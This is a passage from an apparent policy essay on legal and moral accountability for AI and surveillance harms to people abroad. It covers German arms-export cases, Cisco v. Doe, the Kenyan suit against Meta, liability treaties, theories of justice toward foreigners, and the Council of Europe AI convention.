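A recent case on German arms exports could have answered some of these questions. A complainant named Abdalrahman brought it before the Constitutional Court less than a year after the Ramstein ruling. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* calls the result a missed chance to test whether Germany had a duty to protect. It also criticises Germany for licensing arms exports "behind closed doors" and later publishing too little for anyone to review them. The engineer would face a similar difficulty, because people cannot easily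 challenge a licence they do not know about.

The Ramstein test does not suit AI accidents. If a German company's agent escaped from a test and damaged the land registry in Montevideo, the connection to German authority might be close, especially if the test ran on a publicly owned supercomputer. But human rights treaties do not generally bind companies, and an accident is not a systematic violation of them. The duty to prevent cross-border harm would fit this case better, because it applies to lawful activities that go wrong.

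The Ramstein test could apply if a foreign army ran a targeting model in a data centre in Frankfurt. Relatives of someone the army killed would have to show that the model's criteria for telling fighters from civilians were indefensible. The army could keep the model secret, but a German official might be able to demand the model's test results before approving the arrangement.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

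People who cannot make a state protect them may still sue the company that helped harm them, but on 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended one of the main ways for foreigners to do so.

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) are members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, or relatives of members who disappeared. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, to track the movement online, but that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, won a role in the project in 2001. According to the complaint, its engineers in the United States designed software that recognised Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use. Cisco later added video surveillance that, combined with face recognition, helped police find members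 at protests or religious gatherings. The plaintiffs say officials used the system's information about their families to threaten them during torture.

No court has tested these allegations. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, a trial court dismissed the case in 2014 and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The justices had to assume that the allegations were true and decide whether the law allowed the suit.

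The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, one of the few American laws written specifically for foreigners. It lets federal courts hear their claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations" but does not itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa* (2004) the Supreme Court had said that judges could, with great caution, recognise a right to sue over violations of clearly defined and widely accepted international rules.

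The justices held, by six votes to three, that judges may no longer create such rights. Justice Barrett's majority opinion gives two reasons, both about the separation of powers. First, Congress, not the courts, decides who may sue for what, and the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to punish violations of international law. Second, such cases almost always touch on foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president. Even a suit against an American company requires a judge to decide whether a foreign government committed terrible acts. The ruling leaves in place three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, over piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

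One plaintiff, a US citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who only help the torturer. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with that result, so only Justice Sotomayor dissented on this point.

In a dissent that Kagan and Jackson joined on the Alien Tort Statute, Sotomayor argues that the Court should have judged the foreign policy risk case by case. Congress and several administrations had publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to this suit, though it had objected to an earlier one. Sotomayor also argues that refusing a remedy can damage foreign relations. The founders worried about this after assaults on foreign diplomats in the 1780s, when the national government could not offer redress.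 The statute had not flooded the courts either. One study counted 300 suits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

The US government supported Cisco in the Supreme Court, which makes it harder to dismiss the majority's concern about interfering with the president's foreign policy. But the government could have objected in particular cases, so that risk did not require closing the courts to every future victim. The majority's argument about Congress is stronger, because the statute's text creates no right to sue. However, it leaves foreign victims to seek a remedy from a legislature they cannot vote for.

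The ruling matters most for technology designed in the United States and used elsewhere. Earlier decisions had barred claims over conduct abroad, against foreign companies, or based only on general corporate decisions made in the United States. Engineers in California who built a tool for a foreign police force were among the few possible defendants left.

### What victims can still use

Foreigners can still sue American companies for ordinary wrongs such as negligence or wrongful death, under state law or the law of the place of injury. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida found the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group, and awarded $38.3 million to the families of eight men the group had killed. The first suits were filed in 2007, the same year Chiquita pleaded guilty to a crime over the payments. A shopkeeper whom police arrested after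 a false face match would rarely have evidence like that guilty plea to use against the software's maker.

American judges can also send a case to the country where the harm happened. They did this with the claims of Indian victims of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and India later settled with the company for $470 million. A judge might similarly tell the shopkeeper to sue at home, where the company may have no office or money.

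Congress could create a new right to sue, or amend the 1991 Act to cover those who assist torture. That would still help only with the gravest abuses, so a pupil in Almaty who lost privacy to a classroom camera could not sue under it.

Courts in other countries have sometimes accepted claims like those the US Supreme Court rejected. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers pursue claims against a Canadian mining company for alleged violations of customary international law, including forced labour, and the parties later settled. In 2021 French judges put the company Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture, over an internet surveillance system it had sold to Gaddafi's Libya. That case closely resembles the one against Cisco, but because it is criminal, the victims did not need a judge to create a right to sue. These courts can help people harmed by a Canadian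 or French company, but they would usually need some other link to their country before hearing a claim against Cisco.

### The Kenyan case against Meta

Kenya's High Court found such a link to Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. In October 2021, during the Tigray war, a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of ties to a rebel group. Some commenters called for quick action against him. On 3 November, three weeks after the first such post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

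His son Abrham Meareg, the Ethiopian human rights worker Fisseha Tekle and Kenya's Katiba Institute sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. They allege that Facebook's algorithm recommended hateful posts and that Meta moderated content in Africa less carefully than elsewhere. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, they want Meta to demote viral hate, hire enough moderators who know the local languages and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. Their lawyers pointed out that the petitioners included a Kenyan organisation, a foreigner living in Kenya and a foreigner living elsewhere, so the case tests whether one state's constitution can protect all three.

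In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to strike out the case. It argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad, that it had no employees in Kenya and that disputes must go to American courts under Facebook's terms of service. Judge Mugambi refused on 3 April 2025, holding that the court had the power to consider the petition, which concerned decisions by moderators in Kenya that might affect human rights beyond the country.

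The ruling is a narrower victory than some reports suggest. The judge decided only that the petition deserved a hearing, and certified it for a panel of at least three judges. One question for the panel is how far the court's jurisdiction extends when people in Kenya make digital decisions that violate rights elsewhere, so it could still limit the claims of people abroad.

Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). Nineteen months later, the case was still at a preliminary stage. Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) reported that the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. Gathimba adds that the truce in Tigray has collapsed, so similar posts could appear before any trial.

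Kenya's constitution lets anyone go to court over a violation of fundamental rights, so the Kenyan judge did not face the question that decided the Cisco case, which was whether the law had already given foreigners a claim. The location of the conduct supported the plaintiffs in both cases, since Cisco's engineers worked in California and Meta's moderators in Nairobi.

However, the link that helped the Ethiopians may not help later victims. Meta's contractor Sama stopped moderating in Nairobi in March 2023, three months after the petition. If people or software in another country take over that work, a future victim in Ethiopia could not point to decisions made in Kenya. In a case brought by a former moderator, another Kenyan court accepted a broader link, that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. That would remain true whoever moderates the posts,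 but earning money from Kenyans is a better reason to let Kenyans sue than Ethiopians.

States that host such work also have reasons to discourage these suits. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side. If the petitioners win and Meta refuses to pay, they might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

### Proposals for cross-border liability

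A treaty could spare victims some of these disputes by settling in advance who pays and where they can claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* looks for models in nuclear energy, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage. The features it identifies as transferable include strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and compensation funds into which many companies pay. It does not propose a particular institution, arguing that rival states would be unlikely to agree on one.

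Nuclear liability treaties make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault, require it to hold insurance and usually cap what it must pay. They also direct claims to the operator, so victims need not work out which supplier made a faulty part. Victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, and its courts must not treat foreign victims worse because of their nationality or residence.

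An AI treaty could make the developer liable for damage by its own test agents. The registry in Montevideo would then only have to prove that the agent caused its loss. Making the developer liable for all harm would be less fair when criminals misuse a model or a police force ignores its instructions, since the developer may not have been able to prevent the harm. Choosing a court would also be harder than after a reactor accident, which has an obvious location, because one flaw in a model can cause damage in fifty countries on the same day. If only California's courts could hear the claims, a clinic in Peru would need an American lawyer, but if every country's courts could hear them, the developer might face fifty different standards of compensation.

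*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* sorts risks partly by how easy it is to identify the victims and the loss. Private insurers can handle the simpler ones, and some are already testing policies that cover chatbot mistakes. Insurance works less well in countries where few people are insured and courts are weak, so governments or international bodies may have to compensate victims there. But public money is harder to justify for a chatbot company's accidents than for vaccine injuries, because the whole public benefits from vaccination.

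Pooled funds would also be too small for the worst accidents. If ten developers each paid $50 million a year, the fund would have $2.5 billion after five years. That could compensate many hospitals after a cyberattack, but it is half a percent of the $500 billion loss in the earlier example. Preventing an accident on that scale would help people abroad far more than compensating them afterward.

The EU has made it easier for some victims to win compensation. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers only products placed on the EU market, so it would not help a Brazilian pupil whose school bought a system sold only in Brazil. A separate EU proposal on AI liability never became law.

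A liability treaty protects only the people its members agree to protect, and the states with the most dangerous activities may choose not to join. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the other European countries where the fallout landed.

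## Moral arguments for and against counting foreigners equally

Legislators deciding whether to join such a treaty, or to extend their own AI laws to people abroad, face the moral question of how far they may favour their own citizens.

Debates about counting foreigners equally often treat three questions as one: whether a state may let its companies and agencies harm foreigners in ways it would not let them harm citizens, whether it must help foreigners as much as it helps citizens, and whether foreigners should have a say in its rules. The answers can differ. For example, someone could hold that France must not let a factory poison a river that flows into Belgium, that it need not pay Belgian pensions, and that Belgians should be able to speak at the hearing on the factory.

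Three of the earlier examples can test the arguments:

- A foreign ministry's software wrongly flags the student in Lagos, and an official refuses her a visa.
- A company sells face recognition to a police force abroad, which arrests the shopkeeper after a false match.
- A frontier model's safeguards fail, and criminals use it to wipe patient records in Peru.

### Why a state might owe its members more

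The modern debate largely goes back to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*. Rawls argued that a society is unjust if people's wealth and opportunities depend on facts they did nothing to deserve, such as their parents' class. He applied this only within a society. Cosmopolitans argue that nobody deserves their country of birth either, so the same principles should apply worldwide. Statists, as Valentini (2009) describes them, hold that only weaker duties of assistance extend beyond a state's borders.

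The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the statist view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). The argument has this structure:

1. A state must justify inequalities to people if it forces its rules on them and also asks them to accept those rules as their own.
2. Nothing else creates a duty of equality.
3. A state does both of these things to its members, but not to people outside.
4. A state therefore owes equality only to its members.

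In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), Nagel describes each member of a society as both its subject and "one of those in whose name its authority is exercised". He argues that a state enforces its immigration laws against foreigners but does not make them in foreigners' name or ask foreigners to uphold them. He concludes that the state need not justify its choice of immigrants to the people it turns away, provided that it respects their basic rights.

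Critics, including the philosopher A. J. Julius, object that Nagel's argument rewards the wrong rulers, because a conqueror who ruled by force alone and never claimed to represent anyone would owe the conquered less than a democracy owes its citizens. Nagel's defenders reply that real rulers do claim that their subjects ought to obey. That may answer the objection, but it does not help the student in Lagos, whom the ministry excludes by force without asking for her agreement. The ministry excludes her in its citizens' name, so it is odd that the citizens must justify the rule to one another but not to her. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, reconstructs Nagel's argument around citizens' collective responsibility for the rules their state imposes, and also concludes that it fails.

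Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues from coercion alone. Coercion infringes a person's autonomy, so a state must justify it to each person it coerces. Laws on property, contracts and tax coerce everyone who lives under them and determine how much each person ends up with. To justify such laws to the poorest resident, the state must explain why that person has less than others, not merely show that they have enough. It owes no such explanation to people abroad, because those laws do not govern them. Blake considers the theory impartial because the same principle applies to everyone, though it produces different duties in different circumstances.

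Blake's argument covers the Ghanaian nurse in Hamburg, because German law governs her wages, rent and taxes. It is less clear whether Nagel's argument covers her, because she cannot vote for the government that claims to act for its members.

In *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, Caney shares Blake's commitment to autonomy but argues that principles of equality apply worldwide, with or without a coercive state. The difference matters most for the benefits of AI. Suppose a rich country pays for a model that detects cancer early and gives all its hospitals free access. Blake's argument requires the country to include its own hospitals, but does not require it to include a hospital in Lima. For Caney, Peruvians' lack of access would itself raise a question of justice.

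Valentini seeks a position between the two by widening the idea of coercion to include constraints that one state places on people elsewhere and constraints that arise from international systems of rules. American chip controls could be an example. A Malaysian university is not subject to American law as the nurse is to German law, but an American licensing rule can still determine whether it gets the chips it wants. On a view like Valentini's, the United States would owe the university a justification for that rule without owing Malaysians equality in everything.

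In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller starts from nationalism and reaches a conclusion close to the statists'. He argues that members of a nation share an identity and a public culture and make decisions together, so they should largely live with the results, good or bad. Keeping nations equal would mean repeatedly undoing those results, which would leave nations little self-determination. Miller concludes that fellow nationals can demand equality from one another, while foreigners have a claim to the conditions of a decent life.

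Miller also answers the argument from undeserved birthplace. "Arbitrary" can mean that a person did nothing to deserve a trait, or that the trait is irrelevant to how others should treat them. A disability is arbitrary only in the first sense, since it can affect how much help a person should receive. Cosmopolitans therefore have to show separately that nationality is irrelevant. This is a good reply to the quick version of the argument, but it does not show that nationality is relevant.

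The argument that nations should bear the consequences of their own choices is weaker for AI than for a decision such as how much to save or spend. Peru lacks a frontier AI developer more because of the size and wealth of other economies than because of anything Peruvians decided together. The argument also counts against a regulating state that exports risk. If Americans choose light regulation and should bear the costs of that choice, they have no grounds for leaving those costs to a clinic in Lima.

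### Harm

None of these arguments justifies a state harming foreigners more freely than citizens. Nagel holds that basic human rights protect everyone, whether or not they share institutions. Blake's dissertation, *Social Justice and State Borders*, combines equality among people under one legal system with a substantive conception of international human rights. Miller (2012), in *Border Regimes and Human Rights*, argues that the reasons against torturing citizens apply "with equal force to the torture of aliens".

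Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that states sometimes owe foreigners more care than they owe citizens. A government may conscript its citizens living abroad, but not foreigners living there. It may dam a river that lies wholly in its territory even if this harms citizens downstream, but it may not do the same to foreigners if the river crosses a border. At the time, US law capped the liability of civilian reactor operators at $560 million. Goodin notes that if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that cap for damages owed to Canadians. On the same reasoning, a state that capped what AI developers must pay for accidents could not fairly apply the cap to victims abroad.

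Goodin treats settled law as a rough guide to moral principle, so these examples do not prove that the principle is right, but there is a reason for it. Citizens who breathe a factory's smoke may also get jobs and tax revenue from the factory, and they can vote for stricter limits, while Canadians downwind get neither the tax revenue nor the vote. AI does not fit this pattern perfectly, because foreigners also use the models, and a Peruvian doctor may benefit a good deal from one. But the patients whose records disappear did not agree to trade their safety for the doctor's convenience.

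Agreement on harm also counts against Gayer and Viscusi's suggestion to weight foreign losses by what Americans would pay to protect people elsewhere. That approach treats protection as a gift, which makes sense when a government is deciding whether to fund vaccines for another country. It makes much less sense when the danger comes from companies in the government's own country, because people usually aren't allowed to discount the damage they do to their neighbours according to how much they care about them.

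A duty not to harm foreigners cannot forbid every risk, because that would rule out aviation, so officials still have to decide how much precaution is reasonable. A statist could accept that foreigners' lives matter equally in that decision and still hold that the state may spend its own money on its citizens first. It is also often unclear who did the harm. When police abroad misuse software, the state that allowed the sale can argue that it only failed to prevent another government's wrong. That defence is weakest where an official approved the sale after seeing evidence of likely abuse.

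### Special duties as a division of labour

Goodin's theory begins with the general duties that everyone has to everyone else. People carry out many of these duties better if particular agents take responsibility for particular people. If a hundred bathers rush to save one drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. Citizenship similarly assigns each person to a state. A state should therefore normally look after its own citizens first, but only because this is an efficient way of looking after everyone.

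Goodin argues that a state must care for the people assigned to it, whether or not they are useful. He prefers this account to the idea that a nation is a club whose members benefit one another. Such a club would have no reason to support citizens with severe disabilities who could never contribute as much as they received. It would also have to admit foreign workers who had contributed for years, whereas many states deny them full membership.

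Goodin derives the priority for citizens from general duties that are assigned to particular states, so the priority lapses when the assignment fails. He compares a refugee to a hospital patient whom a clerk forgot to put on any doctor's list. All the doctors are then responsible for that patient, just as all states are responsible for people whose own state is unwilling or unable to protect them. Goodin concludes that in the present world giving priority to compatriots is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

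When refugees lose their own state's protection, responsibility for them falls on all states together and on none in particular, so each can easily wait for the others to act. With frontier AI, by contrast, American authorities can inspect a model in California and order its developer to fix it, while Peru's health ministry cannot. The American authorities are like the only person on a beach who can reach a drowning swimmer. On Goodin's theory, their responsibility to prevent an accident in Peru is therefore much more definite than a general duty to help poor countries.

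Critics of the theory object that a poor state might protect its people better by becoming a colony of a rich one. Goodin replies that this would follow only if the people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really served them, and that one of these conditions is normally false. The reply is sound, but it requires Goodin to count self-government among the interests that a good assignment protects, which brings the theory closer to Miller's.

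The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that a government holds its power partly in trust for humanity. He reasons that all people have equal moral worth, that the division of the world into states gives each government control over a share of the world's territory and resources, and that governments' decisions increasingly affect people who cannot vote for them. In his view, a government may still prefer its own citizens, but it must consider outsiders' interests, give them a hearing, and accommodate them at least where its citizens lose nothing by it.

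A duty to help foreigners when doing so barely burdens citizens sounds very small, but several of the gaps in AI law would violate it. When a developer reports to California that a model has attacked a Peruvian ministry, passing the warning on to Peru would usually place almost no burden on Californians. The duty does much less for foreigners where interests conflict, as when an intelligence agency wants to keep a software flaw secret in order to exploit it.

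Empires also called their rule over colonised peoples trusteeship, which is a reason to distrust the word. But Benvenisti's trustees have duties in how they use the power they already hold, and they gain no new power over anyone else.

### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle requires a state to consult the foreigners its decisions affect, even if it could protect them well without doing so. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin argues that democracies usually draw their electorates by territory, nationality or history because people who share these things tend to have linked interests. If linked interests justify deciding together, then everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, wherever they live.

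The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it seems circular, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to require testing of frontier models. Foreign customers may pay higher prices if it passes, and people in Peru face a higher risk if it fails, so who should vote depends on the result. Goodin answers that the electorate should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.

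This removes the circularity, but Goodin accepts that the principle, strictly applied, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. He takes this as an argument for something like world government, though most people would take it as an argument against the principle. If 450 million Europeans and 7.8 billion other people had equal votes on a European AI rule, Europeans would cast about 5 percent of the votes.

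A common response is to give people a say in proportion to their stake. If each European's vote counted ten times as much as an outsider's, Europeans would have about 37 percent of the total vote. For a majority, each of their votes would have to count more than 17 times as much. Whoever set the weights would largely decide the result. A say can also be less than a vote, such as a right to comment, which makes the size of the group less of a problem.

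Being affected by a decision may not be enough to give someone a right to take part in it. In an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband deeply affects the men she rejects, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, a foreign company that loses sales because of a safety rule may have no right to help decide that rule. The principle that affected people should take part is more plausible if it covers only interests that others have a duty to respect, such as safety or freedom from arrest. But then people have to agree on those duties before they can decide who takes part.

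The main rival view is that only people subject to a law should have a say in it. These people must obey the law or face punishment, which affects them differently from a change in prices. They are also a smaller group, and easier to identify, than everyone the law affects. This view explains why a nurse in Hamburg has a strong claim to vote in Germany while most people in Ghana do not.

For AI rules, however, this principle favours the wrong foreigners. The owners of the credit-scoring firm in Lagos would have a claim to a say in the EU AI Act because it binds their firm, but the pupil in Almaty would have none because the Act places no duties on her. The principle cannot help anyone who complains that a law has left them out, because they are not subject to that law. A state could even regulate less and so leave fewer foreigners with a claim to be heard.

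### Abizadeh and Miller on borders

The narrower principle can still lead to a radical conclusion about borders. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a democracy must justify its border regime to foreigners as well as citizens, in institutions where both can participate. Abizadeh's first premise is that a democracy must justify its use of coercion to everyone it subjects to that coercion, through a political process in which they can take part. The second is that border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion, with police dogs, fences, detention and deportation.

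Opponents will want to change "everyone" in the first premise to "every citizen". Abizadeh answers that a people cannot vote democratically on who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Drawing that line also exercises power over the people it excludes, who have no part in drawing it. Abizadeh concludes that nothing in democratic theory justifies limiting the electorate to existing citizens.

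Defenders of national control, such as the philosopher Michael Walzer, reply that a people who cannot choose their new members do not govern themselves. Abizadeh distinguishes having a border from controlling it alone. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, share a border that people cross freely and federal institutions control jointly. Some arguments for having many states are also arguments against closing their borders. If separate states protect people from tyranny by giving them somewhere to flee, this works only if other states let them in. Abizadeh allows one exception, for a minority that needs some control over entry to avoid domination by newcomers.

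Abizadeh proposes an unequal say rather than one equal vote for each person on earth. Foreigners who would gain little from entry would have the weakest say, and those who need entry to have a decent range of choices would have a much greater one. Citizens might have the greatest.

Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that preventing someone from doing one thing differs from forcing them to do something in particular. If Jane refuses to eat with Peter at a certain Thai restaurant, she removes one of his options without coercing him. A Scottish landowner's threat to shoot anyone who lands on a remote island barely affects most people's lives. Miller argues that a border likewise does not infringe people's autonomy if they have enough good options elsewhere, so the state owes them no democratic say.

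Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the restaurant example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going there. She then coerces him, however many other restaurants he could choose. Laws against murder also forbid one thing and leave many others open, so Miller's distinction would imply that they are not coercive either. A servant who is content to stay, but whose master would beat him for leaving, is still under the master's power. Abizadeh adds that Miller made a similar point in 1989 when criticising the economist Friedrich Hayek.

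Miller also compared the state to a householder who may keep out an obnoxious neighbour without holding a vote. Abizadeh agrees that the householder needs no vote, but points out that the neighbour can take part in making the law of trespass. The student in Lagos, by contrast, had no part in making the visa rules.

Abizadeh has the stronger argument about the word "coercion", because a threat of force is still coercive when people can avoid its consequences by obeying. It is less clear that every coercive threat gives a person a right to help make the rule. A law against forging a country's banknotes threatens forgers everywhere, but few people would conclude that the whole world should help write it. Abizadeh can answer that most people would have only a very small say in such a law, but then the coercion principle also covers nearly everyone, which reduces its advantage over the all-affected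 principle.

Miller and Abizadeh agree about people whom a border leaves without adequate options. Miller accepts that preventing such people from acting can infringe their autonomy, and that it then requires democratic justification. An asylum seeker would meet that condition if faulty software kept them out of the only safe country within reach. Miller and Abizadeh disagree about the student, who could study elsewhere.

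### The visa, the export and the failed model

Miller thinks the student still has claims, because somebody who asks to enter a country, unlike a distant stranger, is directly subject to its power. Miller argues that there are procedural human rights, which border regimes often violate, but no human right to move freely across borders. Miller also considers discriminatory selection unjust even where it violates no human right. Under Nagel's much less demanding argument, a ministry that respected basic rights would owe her no justification for ranking Nigerians below others. Abizadeh would let her help decide which criteria the software may use. Miller's position gives the strongest support of the three for an explanation and a correction, because Miller allows the ministry wide discretion over whom to admit but still condemns careless or discriminatory treatment.

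In the shopkeeper's case, the disagreement is mainly about who is responsible. Statists and nationalists can say that his own government should regulate its police. Goodin would answer that the state assigned to protect him is the one that arrested him, so responsibility passes to others, including the state that could have stopped the sale. If the exporting state knew that the police tortured suspects, even a strict statist should object, because approving the sale would help violate a basic right. If the software was merely unreliable and the police otherwise respected the law, the case for leaving the decision to the buyer's country is stronger. The all-affected principle gives the shopkeeper a say in the exporting state's rules, while the rival principle gives him a say only in his own country's rules.

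The positions come closest to agreeing about the frontier model. The patients in Peru ask American regulators to take reasonable care that a danger arising on American territory does not reach them, and each of these theories supports that request. Nagel and Blake restrict equality to members, but that restriction does not apply here because the patients are not asking for a share of American wealth. The criminals' role complicates the case because the developer did not intend the attack, but foreseeable misuse still calls for precautions.

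If the attack happens anyway, a cosmopolitan would help rebuild clinics in Peru as readily as clinics in Ohio. A statist would offer emergency aid, plus compensation to the extent that the developer or its regulator was at fault. Before the attack, the patients would have a say in California's safety law under the all-affected principle and a hearing under Benvenisti's trusteeship. They would have neither under the view that only people subject to a law may help to make it.

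## Ways to give people abroad protection or a say

Statists and cosmopolitans agree that American regulators owe the patients in Peru reasonable care, but an institution has to act on that duty before it protects anyone. One treaty on AI exists, and several international bodies discuss the subject. States can also act alone to protect their own people from foreign systems or foreigners from domestic ones.

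### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in May 2024. States that join must apply it when their public authorities, or companies acting for those authorities, use AI. Article 14 requires them to give people an effective way to complain and enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. Article 17 forbids discrimination "on any ground" in carrying out the treaty.

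Neither article mentions citizenship or location, so if a member state's foreign ministry used software to refuse the student in Lagos a visa, she could argue that both articles apply to her. The ministry could reply that states owe remedies only to the extent that their existing international obligations require them, and courts disagree about how far those obligations reach abroad. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its report on the text that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. Each state also decides which systems affect rights significantly enough to trigger Article 14.

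Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention gave people rights to see the relevant records, to have a person review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Negotiators later replaced these rights with general duties on states (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Germany, France and the Commission thought that wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text, and they could accept a loose treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. People in countries without such a law had more to lose, since the treaty might have been their main protection.

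The terms for private companies are especially loose. States must "address risks and impacts" from companies' activities, but voluntary measures can be enough, and each state declares how it will comply. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations made so far. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union. This leaves out the French company that sells cameras to Almaty. Norway's declaration applies the treaty's principles to private companies without that limit, so it might cover a Norwegian company that sold the same cameras.

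The treaty is clearer than the AI Act about accidents during testing. It exempts research on unreleased systems unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Members must also, "as appropriate", exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including effects that arise during research. If the United States and Australia had been members in June 2026, the US government might have had to tell Australia what it knew about the Medicare breach. But the agent apparently reached no personal information, so American officials could have concluded that the breach had no significant effect on human rights.

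By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty. Five of those states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, are not members of the Council of Europe. Peru and Australia took part in the negotiations but have not signed. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so it does not yet bind anyone. Once it takes effect, its parties will report to a conference of their own representatives, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes. The treaty does not create a court where the student could bring her case.

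### Who sits in the international bodies

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the treaty. Schwab and colleagues point out that five were Latin American, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. By contrast, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, and the second will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026). The UN has also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts from every region, who serve independently of governments and companies.

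The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue discusses it, but neither can bind a state or a developer. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue's mandate as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General Guterres warned at the launch of the panel's first report that without shared rules, governments and people will have less say in the outcome. The companies that could act on such warnings met with a smaller group of governments that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, brought the heads of frontier AI companies to its leaders' table in Évian.

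A government's seat at the Dialogue also does little for people whom that government surveils. Jordan can speak there for the engineer in Amman, but it has bought surveillance technology from Bulgaria. The Chinese government speaks for the Uyghurs, whom it surveils. The Dialogue does admit participants other than governments, so a human rights group could raise the cases of people under surveillance.

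Another series of meetings began with Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, India. The host decides whom to invite, and the commitments are voluntary, though some have had lasting effects. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, a practice that California later made compulsory for large developers. The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated advisers to its second edition, of which three are African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, so a meeting that discussed only dangers would leave out part of what people abroad want a say in.

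National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have formed an international network. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which could help Kenyan officials spot a model's weakness in Swahili. The network has no authority over developers, and the institutes have little. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the institutes in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were given the power to act on their findings.

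Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, criticise this pattern of membership. By "Global Majority" they mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. They argue that frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence without including most of these countries. By Hoxtell's count, the OECD's 38 members, most of them rich, and 10 other states have adopted its principles, which leaves out about three quarters of UN members.

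### What receiving states can demand

A state with no leading AI developer can still regulate the foreign systems that reach its people. Schwab and colleagues checked their twenty jurisdictions for four kinds of rule: duties to assess systemic risk, have models evaluated, respect prohibitions and report serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these areas, but only five had more than one provision in each. The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of a system as its capabilities, so authorities often cannot act until someone misuses it.

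Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues rank among the most demanding in their sample. Existing laws can also protect people, as Brazil's data protection agency showed in Paraná, but its order did not bind the Slovak company that had supplied the software.

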